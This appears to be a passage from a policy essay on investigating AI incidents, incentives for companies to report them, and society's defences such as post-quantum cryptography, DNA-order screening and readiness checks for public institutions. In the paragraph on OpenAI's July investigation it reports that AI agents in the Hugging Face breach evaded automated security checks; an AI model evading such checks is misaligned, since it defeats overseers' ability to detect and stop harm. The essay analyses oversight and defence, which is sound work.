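Public databases can help investigators see patterns across companies, but they mostly contain what companies or reporters have already made public. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach beside a consultancy report with apparently invented citations. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's own reports on its models and 3 from OpenAI. This split probably reflects which company publishes such details more than whose models behave worst. Companies also shared two incidents with METR anonymously, which suggests that some will contribute more if they can avoid bad publicity. A database with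 a confidential section for accredited investigators could encourage them to do so.

Aviation has the best-known model of independent investigation. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, establish the probable cause and recommend changes, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The manufacturer's engineers help with the investigation, but the board controls it.

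In July, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to its offices for a few days and set the terms itself. They could examine roughly the week of the Hugging Face breach, but not the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after the wreckage is gone. The researchers still found that the agents had evaded automated security checks while making less effort to avoid humans. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is better because it runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. But Anthropic signed it voluntarily, and another company could refuse a similar agreement.

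A public board would need powers that METR lacks, especially the power to secure records and question staff without the company's consent. The closest American precedent for investigating computer attacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board set up in 2022, could not compel anyone to testify, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Would a duty to report make companies less candid?

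A company that must report its failures may prefer not to find any. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, and its lawyers might have advised against that if every discovery had led to a fine. The fear is reasonable, and a rough model shows when it applies. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company R, and concealing it costs C if somebody else exposes it, which happens with probability q. A company that looks only at money will report if

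R < q·C

Take invented costs of $30 million for reporting and $100 million for exposure. If outsiders can see the traces, as they could on the German wiki, q might be 60 per cent. Concealment then costs $60 million on average, and the company reports. If only the developer has the evidence, q might be 10 per cent, concealment costs $10 million and the company stays quiet. (OpenAI did tell Services Australia about a breach that the agency had not noticed, so companies do not look only at money.)

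Legislators can raise C or lower R. Raising the fine for concealment until C reaches $400 million would make the company in the second case report, but it would also encourage companies to keep poor records and avoid looking at them. A duty to report therefore has to come with a duty to keep records and search them. Lowering R also encourages reporting, without that side effect. In American aviation, the law keeps the safety board's reports on causes out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they do so within ten days. AI companies could get similar protection for prompt and complete reports, but not for recklessness or for hiding an incident.

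Candour also depends on employees. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, for reasons they dispute, had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. If a law named an official investigator and protected anything employees told that investigator, they would not have to guess which conversations were safe.

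Fear of revealing security secrets is a good reason for a company to limit what it publishes at first, but a weak reason to publish nothing. The first report could name the model, the victim and the kind of harm without describing the method. Only the owner of the faulty software needs the technical details immediately, and the public can have them after the repair. OpenAI followed roughly this order in July and August, when it told the maker of the internal software about a flaw and published its technical report some weeks later. A central archive of such details would attract thieves, so the agency should collect only what it needs.

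A report sent only to officials in California would not have helped the Australian government, so a developer should also have to tell the victim directly, within days of confirming a break-in. Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft has a right to take part. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach, and American investigators would have helped it get OpenAI's records.

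## Building society's defences

Warnings and investigations reduce harm only when somebody can act on them, for example by repairing hospital software before the next attack. Safety frameworks, licences and lawsuits put pressure on the developer. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) examine what everyone else can do about a capability that is already spreading. They call this adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, in which countries prepare for floods as well as cut emissions.

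### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Developers and regulators can intervene at the first two steps, by not building the capability or by restricting access, and adaptation covers the last three.

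The main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent email tailored to one person. The criminal uses an AI model to write such emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff. If an employee falls for one, the criminal gets into the company's files. The worst damage comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state that copies the weapon or learns its weak points. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, applies the same framework to an ordinary financial scam.

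| Intervention | Aim | Weapons manufacturer | Financial scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Fewer attempts | Make staff contact details hard to find, and make punishment likely | Pass laws against such scams and enforce them visibly |
| Defend | Fewer successes | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a second person's approval to open sensitive files | Improve spam filters and public awareness |
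| Remedy | Less damage from each success | Plant false documents among the real ones | Insure or compensate the victims |

The three kinds of intervention multiply each other's effect:

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year by email, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $500,000, so the damage is $10 million a year. AI then makes the emails so cheap that attempts rise to 10,000 and the damage to $100 million. If three measures each halve one factor (the number of attempts, the success rate or the cost of each success), the damage falls to $12.5 million. Real measures will overlap more than this. The criminals who keep trying after a crackdown are probably the more skilful ones, so their success rate may rise.

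Bernardi and colleagues want society to keep repeating three steps: assess the risks from AI, compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. Officials can start assessing early, because large training runs and pre-release tests give clues about upcoming systems. Before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread, for example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on protecting infrastructure.

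Carrying out the responses tends to take longest. Governments needed decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. Cars had been killing people for more than half a century before road deaths began to fall around 1970. The companion essay counts road safety as a success because deaths fell even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving all helped.

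Bernardi and colleagues do not say how well any particular measure would work. Cryptography offers a real test of such measures, because replacement methods were ready before the threat arrived.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi and power grids. Much of it depends on public-key methods, which let two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key, or let one prove its identity with a digital signature. The two main families, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on calculations that are easy to do but impractically hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could reverse them, so the US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016. In August 2024 it published the first post-quantum standards,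 which run on ordinary computers and include ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

On 2 December 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The faults lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

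Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Some technology firms also got a briefing before the public knew much. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, saying the company had heard about "something" it could not yet describe. Everybody else learned that a problem existed but not which algorithms had it. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long officials knew before they warned the public.

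People guessed at the missing information. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the NSA's new advice with its existing advice and concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the web uses, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thought RSA might be adequate for a while (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*), whereas Prince advised treating both RSA and elliptic curves as affected. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also thought people were reading too much into the warnings, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

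This uncertainty slows defenders down. For example, a hospital group might have 400 computer systems, 60 of which use the weakened algorithm, and be able to upgrade 20 systems a month. If the group knows which algorithm is weakened, it can fix all 60 in three months. If it does not know and upgrades systems in random order, it will have fixed about nine of the 60 by then, and will need up to 20 months in total to fix them all.

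The companies have a good reason to keep the method secret, since publishing it would give attackers instructions. They have less reason to hide the algorithm's name, because a skilled reader could confidently guess it from public documents on the first day. Hiding the name is therefore more likely to keep it from hospitals, most of which have few such readers, than from foreign intelligence services, which have many.

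### Why a standard is not yet a defence

NIST's standards had been available for more than two years when the warning came. But to adopt them, an organisation must first find every place where it uses the old methods, and many keep no list. The NSA's advice begins with making one, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The organisation then has to update its software, replace its digital certificates and decide what to do about equipment that cannot be updated. A new method also works only when the computers at both ends of a connection support it.

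| Who has to switch | Earlier plan | After the changes of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | By 2035 | By 2030, under an executive order from earlier in the year |
| Buyers for US national security systems | Only quantum-resistant products from January 2027 | No change |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems sooner |
| Users of NIST's older standards | A draft from 2024 would ban most uses after 2035 | NIST has promised earlier dates |

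Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australian and British agencies joined the call for a faster switch. The NCSC's Richard Horne added that most users should take a measured approach and keep improving their general security, which is sensible advice for a clinic whose biggest weakness is still a forgotten access key.

Part of the switch to post-quantum cryptography has gone quickly. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic from human visitors to its network used post-quantum key agreement. A few browser makers and network companies had turned it on in routine updates, without most users noticing. Digital signatures have lagged because engineers thought they could wait. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once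 they have a capable quantum computer, but attackers can't use one to forge signatures until it exists. Valsorda now considers signatures urgent as well.

The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger in 2015. An organisation is already late if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until attackers can break the old method

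A hospital that must keep each record private for 30 years and needs four years to switch to a new defence will have some records that must stay private for the next 34 years. If attackers will be able to read its old traffic in ten years, a record sent today becomes readable 20 years too early, and one sent on the last day before the switch 24 years too early. Data stolen before the switch therefore remains exposed after the new defence is in place.

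The replacements could have faults too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a further post-quantum signature standard that no working system used. On 30 November, Anthropic published a result on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company said this was not a practical break, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. NIST (2026) looked at the research and remains confident in both standards, and Valsorda regards the result as purely theoretical.

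In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted after the HAWK attack, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI had become good at finding flaws in cryptographic algorithms at an ideal time, while the world was still choosing its new ones. A flaw found in a candidate algorithm causes some embarrassment, but if the same flaw were found after deployment, the algorithm would have to be replaced worldwide, as its predecessors were. Security specialists therefore want organisations to adopt crypto-agility, which means building systems so that they can exchange one algorithm for another without rebuilding everything. This costs more at first, but an organisation that had done it ten years ago would have had much less reason for alarm in December 2026.

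### Screening DNA orders and spotting outbreaks

Biology has no measure as complete as a replacement standard. One of the better avoidance measures is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus from a published sequence would normally need to buy pieces of that sequence. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

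Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who have agreed to screen orders, say they represent about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. That figure overstates the protection, because a determined buyer needs only one careless supplier. In a test described in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A US framework from the same year would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

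AI also makes screening harder. A team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in October 2025 that it had used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins so their sequences looked unfamiliar. Screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. The team warned the programs' makers confidentially, and after updates the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. As with cryptography, the people who could fix the problem heard about it before the public did, but here they also learned exactly what to fix.

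If avoidance fails, disease surveillance can help people respond sooner. Laboratories can look for genetic material from pathogens in sewage or in samples from air travellers. Some sequence all the genetic material in a sample, so they can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. How much time this gains depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 1,000 is infected, instead of one in 100, gives about ten days' more warning, or a little over three doublings.

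Ten days could save many lives if hospitals have masks in stock and know what to do, but it is short compared with the time needed for a vaccine. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and in 2021 the G7 countries adopted a target of 100 days. Better ventilation and stocks of good masks work even against a virus that nobody has identified yet.

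### Can the school or hospital use it safely?

The defences so far concern attackers. A public service can also harm people with an AI system that works as intended, because it lacks the staff or the rules to use it well. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose a way to check for this before a rollout. They assess the institution that will use the system instead of the model, and ask about five things:

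- whether it has an approval process, trained staff and a rollout plan that fits its normal work
- whether it has enough suitable data about the people it serves
- whether qualified people can review the results, overrule them and help those affected
- whether it can pay for the system after the trial ends
- whether privacy, consent and other legal questions have answers

One project in a large national school system estimates children's body measurements from ordinary photographs to find those who may need a health check. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Getting access to more schools took over six more months, because each site needed approvals and the school calendar limited when people could take pictures. The system has now reached about a dozen schools.

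The second project analyses children's reading aloud for signs that they may have trouble learning. Before any wider use, its reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a way to refer children for help, and a procedure to keep the score from becoming a label.

Referrals matter so much because a screening tool can wrongly flag many children, and nurses may take a long time to examine everyone it flags. In an invented example, a school district screens 10,000 children, of whom 500 have a health problem. The tool correctly flags 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, so it flags 450 children with a problem and 950 without one. If the district's nurses can examine 200 children a term, they need seven terms to see all 1,400. In the meantime a teacher may treat the flag as a diagnosis, which is accidental misuse even though the model worked as its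 makers promised.

Legara and colleagues use the answers to choose between no rollout, a trial and wider use. For example, an unresolved legal question might stop a project, while a shortage of trained staff might only keep it small. They set no scores or cut-offs, and two projects are too few to show that the method predicts failures. The method is still useful because it makes a named institution responsible for saying "not yet". It has less effect when a public chatbot is available, since a school cannot pilot a system that its teachers already use on their own phones.

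### Who pays

Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate funding goes to adaptation. They want governments, philanthropists and companies to provide enough funding for adaptation to AI, but they do not say how much is needed or how to divide it among them.

Replacing cryptography alone would be expensive. The White House estimated in 2024 that the switch would cost civilian federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year. Finishing by 2030 would raise the average to nearly $1.2 billion a year, even if the faster schedule didn't increase the total cost. Soghoian expects it would, and worries that rushed changes could also take important systems down.

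Most hospitals, water companies and town councils must pay for their own defences. In their December statement, the NSA and its partners wrote that leading companies in healthcare, energy and other sectors "have the responsibility" to provide secure services, and promised them support. Otto quotes a security executive, Chris Hickman, who expects the most difficulty at critical infrastructure operators that lack the money or staff to move fast. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to protect hospitals and water plants. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that they called for collective action, a phrase that doesn't specify who will pay for a water plant's new equipment.

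AI developers have contributed mostly by offering free use of their models, as in Project Glasswing, and they decide how much to give and to whom. A levy would provide more predictable funding. If five developers each earned $40 billion a year, a levy of half a per cent would raise $1 billion a year for hospitals, open-source maintainers and disease surveillance. A flat levy would not make developers more careful, because they would pay the same whether or not they warned defenders before a release. Legislators could address this by charging more for releases that give defenders less notice.

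Some of the money should go to plans for when a defence fails. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. A hospital that has practised working from paper records for three days can survive an attack that filters failed to stop, whether or not the attack involved AI. Few other measures are as cheap or useful against so many threats, including faults and accidents.

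### Who is in charge

In the United States, NIST writes the civilian cryptography standards, the NSA advises on the most sensitive networks, and the cybersecurity agency CISA helps everyone else. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled cryptography exports. In December the NSA took the lead, and Soghoian found it the most useful source of technical information. NIST published a short statement without naming any algorithms and did not link to it from its home page.

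The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it can benefit when a weakness stays unfixed. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, and points out that only people with access to classified information can say. He wants NIST to speak for the government and independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. That would give hospitals advice from people with no interest in leaving the weaknesses in place.

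The NSA, by contrast, is considering tighter control over AI research on cryptography. According to two unnamed sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, the agency has proposed requiring security clearances for AI company staff who do sensitive cryptography work, and giving itself a first look at any important finding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make these decisions.

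Such a rule would make a company answer to the NSA before it published, and the NSA could stop publication. On paper, that is stronger accountability than any of the state laws provide. But the NSA would hear the company's account in secret and would have its own use for the information, and neither hospitals nor the public could question the outcome.

The pause may also hurt defenders more than attackers. One of the sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' abilities in cryptography before release so that defenders have time to act. They also agree with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies gain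 from fewer research restrictions, but the argument fits the fact that they found weaknesses independently within months.

### Shifting the cost, and losing the race

Critics can object that adaptation lets developers create a danger and leaves the public to pay for protection. If a town council spends $200,000 on new security because of a model it never wanted, it has in effect subsidised the release. The promise of better defences could also encourage developers to release models sooner.

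The usual reply is that the capability would arrive anyway, as it did with GPT-2. Bernardi and colleagues note that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Özcan and colleagues want governments to invest in public and institutional readiness alongside any limits on open weights.

This reply is convincing about the need for defences, but it does not settle who should pay for them. Developers bring forward the date when defences are needed and earn money from doing so, which is a fair reason to charge them a share. The share should probably differ by case. Anthropic and OpenAI did not create the weaknesses they found in elliptic curves or elsewhere, and somebody would have had to pay for the switch to post-quantum standards anyway because of quantum computers. By contrast, the models add the cost of defending against a flood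 of AI-written phishing.

A second objection is that adaptation fails wherever attacking stays easier than defending. How serious this is depends on the field. In cryptography, defenders have the advantage once they have installed a sound method, because each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds almost nothing to the defender's work. Twenty extra bits multiply that number by about a million. In ordinary computer security, the balance depends on who gets a new model first and who has staff to make repairs.

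Biology looks like the hardest area to defend, because an outbreak can outrun screening, surveillance and vaccines. Protection therefore has to depend more on limiting who gets the most capable biological models. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, to give society more time to adapt. In cryptography, a developer could ask for that time and estimate when it would end, but nobody can yet name a date by which the world will be ready for a model that helps a novice make a pandemic virus.
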